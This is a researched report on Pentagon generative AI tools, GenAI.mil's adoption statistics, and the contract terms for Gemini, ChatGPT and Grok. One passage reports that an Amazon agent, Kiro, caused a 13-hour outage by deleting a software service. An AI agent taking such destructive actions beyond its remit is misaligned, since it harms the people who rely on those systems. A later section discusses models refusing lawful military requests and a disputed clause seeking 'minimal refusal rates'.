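The command's first attempt to use a language model had failed. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, staff wanted summaries of crisis meetings that they could feed into templates for different headquarters. The presenters changed every time, and no fixed prompt reliably produced a good summary. Using a model to write code worked better, because a programmer soon notices when a program does not run. Foreign disclosure officers, who decide which documents the command may share with partner nations, used CENTGPT to do a first sort but made the final decisions themselves.

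Moore also described staff using CENTGPT in place of a web search. Without it, staff working on a secret network had to look things up on another computer and retype what they read. This use is riskier than coding because a model cut off from the internet may give an outdated answer that the user can't easily check. Central Command made each user sign a statement accepting responsibility for whatever they passed on.

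These cases show that Claude was not the first language model on the Secret network. Reuters could still be right that Anthropic was the only major AI company supplying its own model there in February 2026, because the earlier tools relied largely on open models or smaller suppliers.

### Ask Sage and the Army's workspace

In May 2025 the Army launched its Enterprise LLM Workspace, which it bought from Ask Sage, a company that former Air Force software chief Nicolas Chaillan had founded two years earlier. Users can choose among models from several companies, and the software can use some models to check others' answers. The U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* (2025) lists OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, Google's Gemini, Mistral and several open models. By January 2026 the workspace offered more than 23 models.

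The contract was worth up to $49 million over five years. After a free 30-day trial, Army units paid for tokens, the small pieces of text AI companies use to measure usage. About 19,000 people signed up in less than 45 days. In June 2025 CDAO added $10 million for one year to extend the service to the combatant commands, the Joint Staff and the Office of the Secretary of Defense, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI office, Army award Ask Sage $10M for GenAI expansion* (2025). Ask Sage advertised authorizations at IL5, IL6 and Top Secret. The Army planned to put the workspace on SIPRNet and higher networks by the end of May 2025, but the plan doesn't show whether or when people began using it there.

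The Army's favourite example was that staff had updated 300,000 personnel descriptions in a week. It calculated that one person, taking ten minutes on each, would have needed 50,000 hours, or 5.7 years. That number of years assumes working around the clock; at 2,000 working hours a year, the job would take 25 years. The Army gave no error rate, and it used the workspace to write the article that reported these figures.

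In November 2025, a month before GenAI.mil opened as a free alternative, the defence contractor BigBear.ai agreed to buy Ask Sage for $250 million. When the purchase closed, BigBear.ai said Ask Sage had more than 100,000 users on 16,000 government teams (Janney, 2026, *BigBear.ai completes $250M Ask Sage purchase*). That count includes users outside the Pentagon.

### Ask Hamilton

The Coast Guard's Ask Hamilton is sometimes listed with these tools, but it was still a prototype when GenAI.mil opened. GovCIO Media & Research's *AI Enables Coast Guard's Workforce to Transform Operations* reports that the service's deputy chief information officer was already presenting it as a help to the workforce in 2025. But the U.S. Coast Guard's *ALCOAST 498/25* (2025), a 17 December order listing the approved tools, does not include it, and MyCG's *AI tools update* (2026) still listed it as "coming soon"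 in July 2026.

The Coast Guard is building Ask Hamilton to answer questions from its own manuals and records. A marine inspector could ask which rules apply to a particular vessel instead of carrying the regulations aboard. Commander Jonathan White, who leads the work, told DefenseScoop that the tool was "not a generic chatbot" but did not name the underlying model (*Coast Guard hustling to refine and scale genAI 'Ask Hamilton' prototype*, 2026).

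| Tool | Models | Highest network | Users | Known cost | Position in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPRGPT (Air Force) | Undisclosed; reportedly Gemini and Claude | NIPRNet, IL5 | More than 700,000 in total | One support contract, about $1.2 million a year | Shut down |
| CamoGPT (Army) | Open models from Meta, Google and Mistral | SIPRNet, IL6 | 75,000 in August 2025 | No public figure | Running, mainly for research and development |
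| CENTGPT (Central Command) | Undisclosed | SIPRNet | More than 500 in October 2024 | No public figure | Unclear |
| Donovan (Scale AI) | Cohere's Command; later Defense Llama | SIPRNet; later agreement reaches Top Secret | No public figure | Part of a five-year, $100 million agreement | Under contract |
| Ask Sage (commercial) | More than 23 in the Army's workspace | Top Secret, by the company's account | More than 100,000, including other agencies | $49 million ceiling, plus $10 million | Available to the Army |
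| Ask Hamilton (Coast Guard) | Undisclosed | Not public | Prototype | No public figure | In development |

The $100 million agreement also covers Scale's other AI tools, according to GovConWire.

### Why the department wanted one portal

Emil Michael, the under secretary who launched GenAI.mil, said one reason for it was that staff did not know where to go for AI or what they could use it for, and "the rules were unclear" (DefenseScoop, 2026). He said there were just 80,000 AI users in December 2025.

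That number is hard to reconcile with NIPRGPT's 700,000 users. Fortune (2026) interpreted it as users of commercial AI tools, which would exclude the services' own chatbots, and NIPRGPT's total includes anyone who tried it once. But Ask Sage alone claimed more than 100,000 users, though not all of them worked for the Pentagon. Michael had an interest in a low starting point. He said at the launch that the department had "very little to show" for five years of AI work (DefenseScoop, 2025), which doesn't give the earlier tools enough credit.

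His point about the rules was better supported. From April 2025 the Air Force encouraged its people to use NIPRGPT while the Army blocked it. The Coast Guard, which works on Pentagon networks but belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, also had to follow that department's policy. A single portal did not entirely fix these inconsistencies. One paragraph of the July 2026 update required Coast Guard members to use DHSChat, Homeland Security's chatbot, for sensitive data, while another also allowed GenAI.mil and Microsoft's Copilot Chat.

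Officials also objected to paying for the same thing several times. Garciga complained in June 2025 that everybody "was doing a science project" to copy what companies already sold, and some AI companies had made the same criticism of NIPRGPT. But GenAI.mil also created duplication, since it opened as a free portal when CDAO was six months into its one-year purchase of Ask Sage. The day before GenAI.mil opened, Ask Sage (2025) announced a rollout across the Defense Health Agency, which runs military health care.

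The in-house tools also had trouble keeping up with commercial models. CamoGPT's team depended on whatever open models other companies published, and Bullock had expected NIPRGPT to fall behind. Ask Sage did not have this problem because it already sold access to current models from several suppliers.

### What users stood to lose

One argument for keeping the older tools was their military knowledge. CamoGPT based its answers on Army doctrine and training materials, whereas GenAI.mil's commercial models had been trained mostly on internet data, according to DefenseScoop's *Army's CamoGPT won't be phased out* (2026). CamoGPT also used general models, and its advantage came from retrieval, in which software finds relevant passages in a set of documents and gives them to the model with the question. Another portal can do the same if someone loads the documents. Defense Llama's tuning is harder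 to replace because Scale changed the model itself. An Army engineer on the CamoGPT team also wanted a specially trained model to handle the Army's acronyms and doctrine.

GenAI.mil also opened with one company's models, while the Army's workspace had more than twenty. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*, Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argued that different models suit different tasks and that no single one would be enough. Koppelman and Spendley's *Did The Pentagon-OpenAI Deal Kill BigBear?* reported Chaillan's complaint that even after the portal added models, users would have to start again whenever they switched between them. Chaillan was defending his own product, and the article's publisher had an affiliate that was betting against BigBear.ai's shares. The complaint is still fair for anybody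 who wants to compare two models' answers about a long document.

By early February 2026, every service except the Coast Guard had chosen GenAI.mil as its main platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. But the Army kept its workspace for general use and CamoGPT for testing AI agents and other new capabilities. GenAI.mil handled only unclassified work, so it could not replace any tool on SIPRNet. BigBear.ai later focused on classified work. ExecutiveBiz's *BigBear.ai Retires Ask Sage Brand, Rolls Out Air-Gapped GenAI for DOW* reported that in July 2026 the company dropped the Ask Sage name for Pentagon customers and offered a rebuilt platform for IL6, along with a device that runs models locally at up to Top Secret.

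## GenAI.mil and Gemini on the unclassified network

GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025 with only Google's Gemini for Government. The site's menu listed Claude, ChatGPT and Grok as coming soon, but in February 2026 Gemini was still the only model users could open. The department added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

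Many staff first heard of the portal from a pop-up on their work computers, with a link and the line "I want YOU to use AI". In DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here*, a senior Army official recalled colleagues wondering whether someone had hacked their machines. *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025), from the department's news service, reports that others suspected a cybersecurity test. Posters and a message from Hegseth confirmed that the portal was genuine. He told everyone to "log in, learn it and incorporate it into your workflows immediately" and to treat AI as a "teammate".

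Users needed a common access card (the department's smart identity card) and a computer on the unclassified network to open the site. The department counted about 3 million service members, civilians and contractors as potential users.

### What Gemini could do, and with what data

At launch, Gemini could answer questions, draft and summarise text, search the web and work from uploaded files. Google Cloud (2025) suggested using it to summarise policy handbooks, pull key terms out of statements of work and write "detailed risk assessments for operational planning". Most of its examples were office work, but the last is closer to military operations.

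Google runs the service in its commercial cloud and separates government data with software controls rather than separate data centres. Karen Dahut, who heads Google's public sector business, argued in Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) that this lets the company clear new models faster than its competitors. GenAI.mil users got Gemini 3.1 Pro in April 2026, eight weeks after commercial customers. Dahut was promoting Google's product, but eight weeks is a short delay for a military network.

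The department certified the portal for controlled unclassified information (CUI) at IL5, so staff could enter a draft contract or an internal planning document. A January 2026 Marine Corps order, *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance*, allowed CUI but barred personally identifiable information, health information and anything classified. The Navy's rules also excluded personal and health data, according to CDO Magazine (2026).

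These limits fit poorly with how people used the portal. Troops told DefenseScoop in December that they or their peers used it for awards packages and performance reviews, which normally name someone. Google later suggested using it for award submissions. A careful user could leave out the name and add it afterwards, but it is tempting to paste in the whole file. The Marine Corps has since loosened the rule. Its current guidance, on the Semper Admin Portal's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform* page, permits 36 categories of personal information but still bars health and classified data.

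Users also wanted to know who could read their prompts. Google promised never to use the department's data to train its public models, but that promise does not cover how long prompts are kept or which officials can read them. Several service members told DefenseScoop that they had no clear answer on either point.

### What "over a million users" meant

On 2 February 2026, a Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that GenAI.mil had attracted "1.1 million unique users." That means about 37% of the department's 3 million people had used the portal in its first eight weeks. The figure counts each person once, so it does not distinguish regular users from people who tried the portal only once.

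Much of the growth came at the beginning. By Dahut's account, the portal had 500,000 users within a week and a million within a month, but didn't reach 1.3 million until about the end of April. Growth picked up again in early summer. CDAO (2026) counted more than 1.6 million people by 23 June, and Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reported nearly 1.7 million on 2 July. Orders may explain some of this growth. The Navy had told its commands to move to GenAI.mil by 30 April, and in May the Marine Corps required every Marine to take an AI course whose lessons link to the portal.

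The latest figures conflict. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, the deputy under secretary for research and engineering, said on 22 September that 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil. Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure larger than Mazol's running total. They cannot both be right if they count people in the same way. Mazol may have been repeating a number from the summer, and use may have jumped after ChatGPT and Grok arrived. The weekly figure might also count visits, or count a person once for each model.

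At a Hudson Institute event in June, Emil Michael said that 1.5 million people were "using AI every day", according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*.

| Date | Figure | What the figure describes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 2025 | 500,000 | Users within a week of launch | Nextgov |
| Early January 2026 | 1 million | Users within a month of launch | Nextgov |
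| 2 February | 1.1 million | Unique users to date | DefenseScoop |
| 1 May | Over 1.3 million | People who had used it | War Department |
| June | 1.5 million | People "using AI every day", in Michael's words | DefenseScoop |
| 23 June | Over 1.6 million | People who had used it | CDAO |
| 2 July | Almost 1.7 million | Users | Kelley |
| 22 September | 1.7 million | People who had used it, about 500,000 of them nearly every day | Harper |
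| 24 September | Over 2 million | Users in one week | Graham |

Officials usually measure this growth from a doubtful baseline of 80,000 AI users, and they disagree about its date. Michael dated it to December 2025, while Mazol dated it to the start of President Trump's second term, eleven months earlier. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use* (Rogelberg, 2026) takes its percentage from Michael's version. If Mazol's date is right, some of that increase happened before GenAI.mil existed.

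Gemini was on GenAI.mil from the first day, and the portal had 500,000 users a week later. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* mistakenly treated the 80,000 as GenAI.mil's own users at launch and credited the later growth to Gemini's arrival. The article also reported in June that ChatGPT and Grok were already on the portal, more than two months before they were added.

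### Forty-four prompts each

The Next Web took Michael at his word and reported "1.5 million daily users". The department's own figures for prompts make this very unlikely.

In May 2026, the research and engineering office reported 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). That is about 44 prompts per person over roughly five months, or two a week, whereas revising a memo with a chatbot can easily take ten prompts in one sitting.

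The same total also limits how many people could have been using the portal each day. There were about 115 working days between the launch and the 22 May article, so 57 million prompts come to about 500,000 per working day. If each person sent only one prompt a day, Gemini would have had about 500,000 users on an average working day, but the real number was probably much lower.

The prompt count may be older than the article, because the same post gave 870,000 agent sessions when a Pentagon official had already reported 1.1 million by mid-April. If the statistics date from early April, the daily average rises to about 670,000 prompts, still less than one for every two of the 1.5 million daily users Michael cited. Use could have increased by June, but prompts would have had to more than double for each of those users to average even one a day.

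The average also hides differences between users. If a tenth of them, 130,000 people, wrote four-fifths of the prompts, they would have written about 350 each, or three per working day, and everyone else about ten over the whole period. This pattern is common for new software, and it would mean that a fairly small group of people had changed how they worked while most had only tried the tool.

Mazol's estimate in September is easier to believe. He told the DefenseTalks conference that "about half a million" of the 1.7 million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day, but did not explain how the department identified them. Michael most likely meant that 1.5 million people had used the portal, since CDAO's count of people who had ever used it was just over 1.6 million later that month.

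### Five of six branches, or all of them

In February, the official who gave DefenseScoop the user count also confirmed that five of the six military branches had adopted GenAI.mil over their older systems, "minus the [U.S. Coast Guard] for now". A week later, the War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* described "adoption spanning every Military Service".

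The two statements seem to use "adoption" in different senses. Coast Guard members could use the portal from December, when the service announced it to all personnel as an addition to its approved tools. The release is therefore correct if adoption means that people in every service had access to GenAI.mil and some used it, but wrong if it means that every service had made GenAI.mil its preferred platform. The department could also argue that the Coast Guard does not count because it belongs to Homeland Security.

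The five services that adopted GenAI.mil committed to it to different degrees. The Navy went furthest. A 28 January memo made GenAI.mil mandatory and gave all commands until 30 April to switch, according to Executive Gov. Commands also had 15 days to report every generative AI tool they used or planned to use on classified and unclassified systems. The Marine Corps ordered its people to consolidate general-purpose AI work on the portal. DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps makes GenAI.mil its official enterprise AI platform* quotes the service's AI lead, Captain Christopher Clark, calling it "the first true enterprise solution" for Marines. The Army, Air Force and Space Force declared their support on social media, and the Army kept its other tools running.

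The "five of six" figure therefore counts policy decisions, several of which were only days old when the official gave it. Some Navy commands still had almost three months to comply. The department has not released user numbers by branch, so outsiders cannot compare how much Marines and airmen use the portal.

Gavin Kliger, the Pentagon's chief data officer, told Nextgov in April that the growth had been "organic" because the department offered the tools without prescribing how to use them. Nobody ordered staff to use Gemini for a particular task, but Hegseth had told everyone to log in and the Navy had set a deadline, so some of the million-plus users were presumably following instructions. Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary in the research and engineering office, said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) that leaders were "cattle-driving" everything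 into GenAI.mil.

### Uses and claimed savings

Most of the early uses troops described to DefenseScoop were administrative, such as writing emails, memos and orders. An infantry corporal wrote his company's standard operating procedures with Gemini's help. He made an outline, told the model what to include, and found that the draft covered points he had not considered. A reservist used it for 60-day training plans, which came out "fine" but lacked the Army's doctrinal terms and contained some generic filler. Both men warned that Gemini's answers could be wrong.

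Michael's favourite example was an annual report to Congress. He said an employee could load the papers into GenAI.mil and have it draft in five hours a report that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. He was speaking as an imagined employee and named no actual report, so the figures are illustrative. It is also unclear whether the five hours include checking the draft. Someone who has only read the model's summary may miss a wrong number that a person who had spent 200 hours with the source documents would often spot.

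Even if Michael is right, the saving would be modest. Rogelberg cites a Government Accountability Office figure of about 1,400 mandated reports in 2020. If Gemini saved 195 hours on each, the department would save about 273,000 hours a year, or the full-time work of about 137 people.

Glassman told a similar story about a short-staffed team that owed Congress a report. He told them to use GenAI.mil and do their best, and a week later they said the result was the best report they had written in five years. The team was judging its own work, and Glassman did not identify the report. He said the department had lost "some really, really good people" through its resignation programme, which suggests that staff were also using Gemini to cover for missing colleagues.

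Kliger's team gave more specific examples. Someone at Navy Recruiting Command used Gemini to build a database for managing personnel and accounts in three months instead of several years, and expected it to save ten weeks of labour annually. A laboratory director at the Defense Logistics Agency cut the drafting of statements of work "from weeks to hours" and helped secure $1 million in last-minute funding. These successes are plausible, but the department picked them and has not published any failures. It also made the general claim that staff are "cutting many tasks from months to days" in official releases in May and June, but did not list the tasks.

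Glassman told DefenseScoop that there would not necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for all the gains, just as nobody could fully measure what offices gained by replacing typewriters with PCs. His argument is fair for the department as a whole but less convincing for a single task, because an office could time how long it takes to write a dozen reports with Gemini and a dozen without.

### The agent builder

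On 10 March 2026, the department added Agent Designer, a Google tool that lets staff build AI agents by describing what they want in ordinary language. The software guides them through the setup. In its announcement, *Launch of Agent Designer*, the department suggested agents that write after-action reports, turn images containing CUI into memos or analyse financial data. *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026), a post by a Google executive, added simpler examples, such as preparing reading material before a meeting.

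A staff officer who writes a report after every training exercise, for example, has to upload the notes and explain the required format to the plain chatbot each time. With Agent Designer, the officer describes the format and steps once, and the agent applies them to each new set of notes. Colleagues can also use the agent. The officer is still supposed to review every draft.

A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense in *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) that staff had built more than 103,000 agents within five weeks. They had also recorded 1.1 million sessions, each counted as one person using one agent once, or about 11 sessions per agent. Since the most popular agents can account for thousands of sessions, many of the others must have been used very little. By then the portal was averaging about 180,000 sessions a week, roughly one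 for every seven people who had ever used GenAI.mil.

In a 1 May release, the War Department described staff "deploying hundreds of thousands of agents", at least two to three times the April count. DefenseScoop still put the number at "more than 100,000" in June, so the release may have counted something else, perhaps each time someone started an agent. It is also possible that staff built that many more agents in two weeks.

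Agents that act without supervision have caused problems elsewhere. Breaking Defense cited reporting that Kiro, an Amazon agent, caused a 13-hour outage by deleting a software service to rebuild it. An agent can only do this kind of damage if it can change other systems, and GenAI.mil's agents seem to have had little ability to do so.

### Training, complaints and missing features

CDAO promised free training at launch in *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), and the portal had a training page from the start. But nine days later, people told DefenseScoop they had received no formal training or comprehensive guide beyond a ban on uploading personal data. A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force refused to use the tool until somebody explained which tasks it was for. He said he didn't feel forced to use it, despite what Hegseth had written.

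Training lagged behind use. Parameter, a secondhand source on this point, reported that 26,000 people had completed training as of March, when 1.2 million had used the portal. In June, Michael said 50,000 had signed up and that there was a waiting list, which he presented as a sign of enthusiasm, but more than 95% of users had not signed up. To address this, the Marine Corps required all Marines to take a one-time course of about 45 minutes, set out in *Mandatory Completion of the Basic Artificial Intelligence Course*. CDAO also formed a GenAI.mil Task Force that works directly with units such as the 82nd Airborne Division (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*).

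Lack of training made one technical complaint more serious. By default, Gemini adds material from the web to its answers. CDAO advertised this as a safeguard that "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations" (plausible but false statements). A defence official told DefenseScoop that the same feature was "catastrophic for accuracy in any context". The official said earlier tools let units choose the documents a model consulted, whereas Gemini could draw on stored web pages that nobody in the unit had checked. Users could switch the web feature off, but the official thought a beginner would not know to look for the setting.

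The official's criticism is too sweeping, because which setting is safer depends on the question. Someone asking about a recent change in travel rules is probably better off with a cited web page than with an answer based only on the model's training data. But a mechanic who needs the current torque value for a helicopter part should get it from the official manual rather than an old copy on a hobbyist's site. Users need some training to recognise the difference. In June 2026, CDAO moved GAMECHANGER, its search tool for more than 50,000 defence policy documents, onto the portal, which should help with questions about the department's own rules.

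Opinions of the product varied widely. A senior Army official called Gemini one of the better models the service had received, "if not the best". Another defence official said people were "furious" that GenAI.mil offered less capability than NIPRGPT, and feared that the department was locking itself into a set of disconnected commercial products. Tyler Saltsman, whose company EdgeRunner AI sells competing models to the military, worried that users could not tell what was in Gemini's training data, though this concern applies to any commercial model the military chooses.

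Some gaps remained in September 2026. An official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems could be done there in 20 minutes. The official complained that GenAI.mil had no API (the connection other software uses to send work to a model) and did not work inside the official's email, and added, "I can't build agents." The last complaint is puzzling because Agent Designer had been available for six months. The official may not have known about it, or may have meant agents that can operate other programs. If the official meant the latter, GenAI.mil's agents are closer to reusable instructions than to assistants that answer email and book travel by themselves.

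The comparison of 20 minutes with four hours is one person's impression, and slow government computers may explain part of the difference. Another official in the same article was so keen on AI that staff had to run every piece of work through a model at least once before bringing it in.

### Unmeasured accuracy

The department has not published error rates for Gemini on GenAI.mil or any other assessment of the quality of its answers. It also has not disclosed how often users find mistakes or how many they miss in finished documents. When Breaking Defense asked about safeguards for agents, an official answered that the IL5 authorization showed they met "rigorous security controls". IL5 concerns data protection, so the authorization does not show that a model's summaries are accurate.

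Robert Malpass, a deputy chief at CDAO, has praised a test team that evaluates the safety and reliability of AI workflows, so the department may well have unpublished results. For a simple but useful study, CDAO could take a few hundred documents that staff had drafted with Gemini and approved, have specialists check them against their sources, and publish the share containing a factual error.

The Next Web argued that errors carry fairly low risk in this kind of work because a human reviewer can catch a misquoted statistic in a draft. That is probably true of job descriptions, but it is less reassuring for reports to Congress, which legislators use to oversee the department and usually cannot check for themselves. Some of the troops who spoke to DefenseScoop asked whether anyone should use the portal for the risk assessment worksheet that a unit fills in before going to a rifle range, or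 for the weather analysis before a drone flight. They also asked who would be to blame if a mistake went unnoticed and someone got hurt.

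## How ChatGPT and Grok came to GenAI.mil

On 22 December 2025, thirteen days after opening GenAI.mil with Gemini, the department signed and announced an agreement with xAI to add Grok. On 9 February 2026 it announced a partnership with OpenAI to add ChatGPT. Neither model was running on the portal when Reuters reported on the Pentagon's push on 11 February, and staff could not open either until 31 August.

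### Missed dates

The Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI* first gave "early 2026" as the launch date for Grok. In a January speech at SpaceX's headquarters in Texas, Hegseth said Grok would "go live later this month", as Lopez reported in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. In March, the department was still looking forward to deploying Grok on the portal "in the very near future", according to a statement quoted by the gaming site Attack of the Fanboy.

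The department at first gave no date for ChatGPT, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon adding ChatGPT to its enterprise generative AI platform*. In June, Mohammed Husain, who leads OpenAI's delivery of cyber projects, told a conference that he expected a broader announcement in "early July" (Defense One's *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*, 2026). ChatGPT launched about eight weeks after early July.

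| Date of statement | Model | Expected opening | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2025 | Grok | "Early 2026" | The department |
| January 2026 | Grok | Later that month | Hegseth |
| 9 February 2026 | ChatGPT | No date | The department |
| March 2026 | Grok | "In the very near future" | The department |
| 16 June 2026 | ChatGPT | "Early July" | OpenAI's Husain |
| 31 August 2026 | Both | Open to users | The department |

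From announcement to launch, Grok took 252 days and ChatGPT 203.

Some reporters treated the announcements as launches. In February, Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026) said that the portal had "added the controversial Grok" just before Christmas and that, of the four companies' models, only Claude was still missing. In July, Edwards's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) also counted xAI's models among those already on the portal. The department's March statement, which described Grok in the future tense, is better evidence, and Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) found no announcement of a Grok deployment before 31 August.

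### What took so long

Work on a version of ChatGPT that could handle controlled unclassified information began only in February, according to Nextgov. The announcement that month therefore came early in its development.

Army staff had been able to use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud since 2025, but OpenAI and the department still had to build a separate copy of ChatGPT for the portal. A former defence official who had worked on such preparations called them "arduous". Engineers have to find computing power, track users and what each may see, assemble the data the model will draw on, and anticipate what people will ask. The official told Nextgov that while DISA builds this environment, the National Security Agency (NSA) looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out.

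Cameron Stanley, the head of CDAO, said on 30 June that an authority to operate can take up to two years and that the software or model may be out of date by then, Edwards reported. Seven months is fairly quick by that standard. The department was testing AI agents that write some of the compliance paperwork.

In his January speech, Hegseth said the department would treat slow authorizations and testing as "operational risks", and he announced a "barrier removal SWAT team" with the power to waive any requirement not set by law. Both models still took more than six months. Either the team did not waive the main security checks, or those checks were not the only cause of the delay.

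The reasons for Grok's delay are less well documented than those for ChatGPT's. xAI and SpaceX did not respond when Vincent asked about the launch. Musk had merged the two companies earlier in the year, and the product the department had announced as "xAI for Government" launched as "Starshield AI's Grok for Government". The possible explanations for the delay are guesswork. The reorganisation may have meant more paperwork, and the NSA's reported security concerns about Grok may have contributed. Since the two models opened on the same day, the portal may also have needed work, or officials may have wanted one big announcement.

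### Against the 30-day target

The department aims to field new models within 30 days of their public release. The age of the model when users got it is a better test of that target than the 203 and 252 days, which run from the announcement of a partnership and so don't test it fairly.

ChatGPT Mil, the military version of ChatGPT, ran GPT-5.4 Terra on launch day, and a person familiar with the work told Vincent that GPT-5.6 Terra would follow soon. Defense One had reported on 16 June that GPT-5.4 was already available to federal agencies through Amazon's cloud. If that was the same model or a close relative, it was at least 76 days old when it reached GenAI.mil, more than twice the target. The department did not name the version of Grok in its announcement, so the same calculation is not possible for Grok.

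Gemini 3.1 Pro took eight weeks to reach the portal, even though Google's service had been running there for months. Thirty days looks ambitious for updating an approved service and unrealistic for adding a new one. The time GPT-5.6 took to arrive would be a fairer measure of OpenAI's speed than the time the original launch took.

### What users got

ChatGPT Mil launched with chat, file uploads, projects and custom GPTs, versions of the chatbot that users set up for a repeated task, such as filling out travel forms. It also has an "Offline Search capability" that gives citations. The Department of War advertised Grok's choice of reasoning modes and its reusable "playbooks", and suggested using it for market research and supply chain work. ChatGPT Mil and Grok are both cleared for IL5, as Gemini is.

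In *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, Lopez says three models give users "a first, second and third opinion". A defence official told Nextgov that Gemini was better for searching and ChatGPT for working with text. This is one person's preference, but it is a sensible reason to offer more than one model.

The August announcement of Grok did not mention the live information from X that the department had called "a decisive information advantage" in December. The feature may have been dropped, postponed or just left out of the press release. A live feed would help users follow a breaking event, but it would also let anyone with an X account put false material in front of the model.

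### The terms for unclassified use

The Pentagon wanted each company to accept "all lawful uses" of its models. Google and xAI agreed first. OpenAI followed in February after months of deliberation over whether its employees would accept the deal, according to the Semafor news report *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026). Some employees favoured the deal because they did not want to give xAI's Grok an advantage.

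Two reports published on 11 February seem to disagree about whether OpenAI loosened its restrictions. Reuters, in the story carried by The Jerusalem Post, said that OpenAI had agreed to remove many of its usual user restrictions, although some guardrails remained. Albergotti wrote that OpenAI was supplying the same ChatGPT that civilians use, with its standard guardrails, and that ChatGPT might refuse some prompts.

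Reuters reported that OpenAI gave up its written rule, and Albergotti reported that it did not retrain the model. Both reports can be right, because OpenAI can change what users are allowed to do without changing which requests the model refuses. In 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson said company policy barred the use of its models to develop weapons. Suppose an engineer at an Army arsenal asks ChatGPT to compare explosives for a new artillery shell. Under that policy, the engineer would be breaking the rules even if the model answered. A lawful-use clause would allow the request, since designing shells for the Army is legal. But a model trained to serve the public may still decline, because it has learned to refuse questions about explosives.

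OpenAI's own description is harder to interpret. *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) promised a "custom version" with safeguards "at the model and platform level" that support "all lawful uses". "Custom" may refer only to the government cloud and the isolation of the data, which would fit Albergotti's account. The phrase about safeguards could mean that OpenAI had adjusted them to avoid blocking lawful requests, or it could just restate the contract. Albergotti was also describing the plan in February. Engineers then worked on the product for more than six months, and its refusals may have changed.

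According to Albergotti, Google and xAI went further than OpenAI and removed some "model-level restrictions". He did not say which ones, and the companies did not immediately respond to him. A company can loosen a model's restrictions by retraining the model, rewriting its standing instructions or switching off a filter. Changes to instructions and filters are easy to reverse, while retraining produces a different model.

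These differences probably matter less for work on GenAI.mil than they seemed to in the public argument. OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Nextgov that they did not want the portal's models used for combat, and OpenAI said ChatGPT was poorly suited to it anyway because it needs connectivity and computing power. Staff who draft transport requirements will seldom encounter a rule about weapons. OpenAI also told Reuters that the deal covered only unclassified use and that anything beyond that would need a new or modified agreement. It signed an agreement for classified networks 18 days after the ChatGPT announcement.

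### The "minimal refusal rates" document

The Pentagon also wanted models that refused less often, according to contract papers that The Intercept obtained through its lawsuit. One of them, P00003, is an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement. Under it, OpenAI was to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates".

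The Intercept found no description of the requests that these models should stop refusing, which makes the phrase hard to judge. A refusal rate is the share of a given set of prompts that a model declines. If testers ask 1,000 ordinary questions about munitions and doctrine and the model declines 200, cutting that to 10 would solve the problem that Scale AI demonstrated with Defense Llama. But a low rate would be alarming if the prompts included requests to track American protesters. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute took the phrase to mean "little or no safeguards". That is possible, but it could also mean only that the models should answer ordinary military questions.

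OpenAI and the government signed a separate document on 6 February, which indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of P00003. The clause describes models that OpenAI would refine for national security problems. The Intercept reported nothing that identifies ChatGPT on GenAI.mil as one of them, although the signing took place three days before the ChatGPT announcement.

OpenAI and the department deny that the clause was in the final contract. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the department. He said OpenAI rejected the clause and the department agreed to remove it. Department spokesperson Jacob Bliss said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

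The Intercept's request covered only final, executed contracts, and none of the released documents was marked as a draft. When the outlet asked about P00003, the Justice Department attorney representing the Pentagon first confirmed that it was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had also contacted OpenAI, the attorney told the outlet to disregard the confirmation because the department needed time to investigate. Days later, the attorney said the document was not the final version and promised the correct one, but gave no firm date.

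Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant in the research and engineering office, suggested in an interview that there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing". He said he would explain fully how the department came to release and confirm the wrong document, then stopped replying.

The department did ask for the wording. OpenAI's denial depends on this, since Evans said the department proposed it and OpenAI turned it down. The two sides also signed a document on 6 February that referred to P00003. It is unclear which text they agreed to, because the same number could have covered both a draft and a revised final version.

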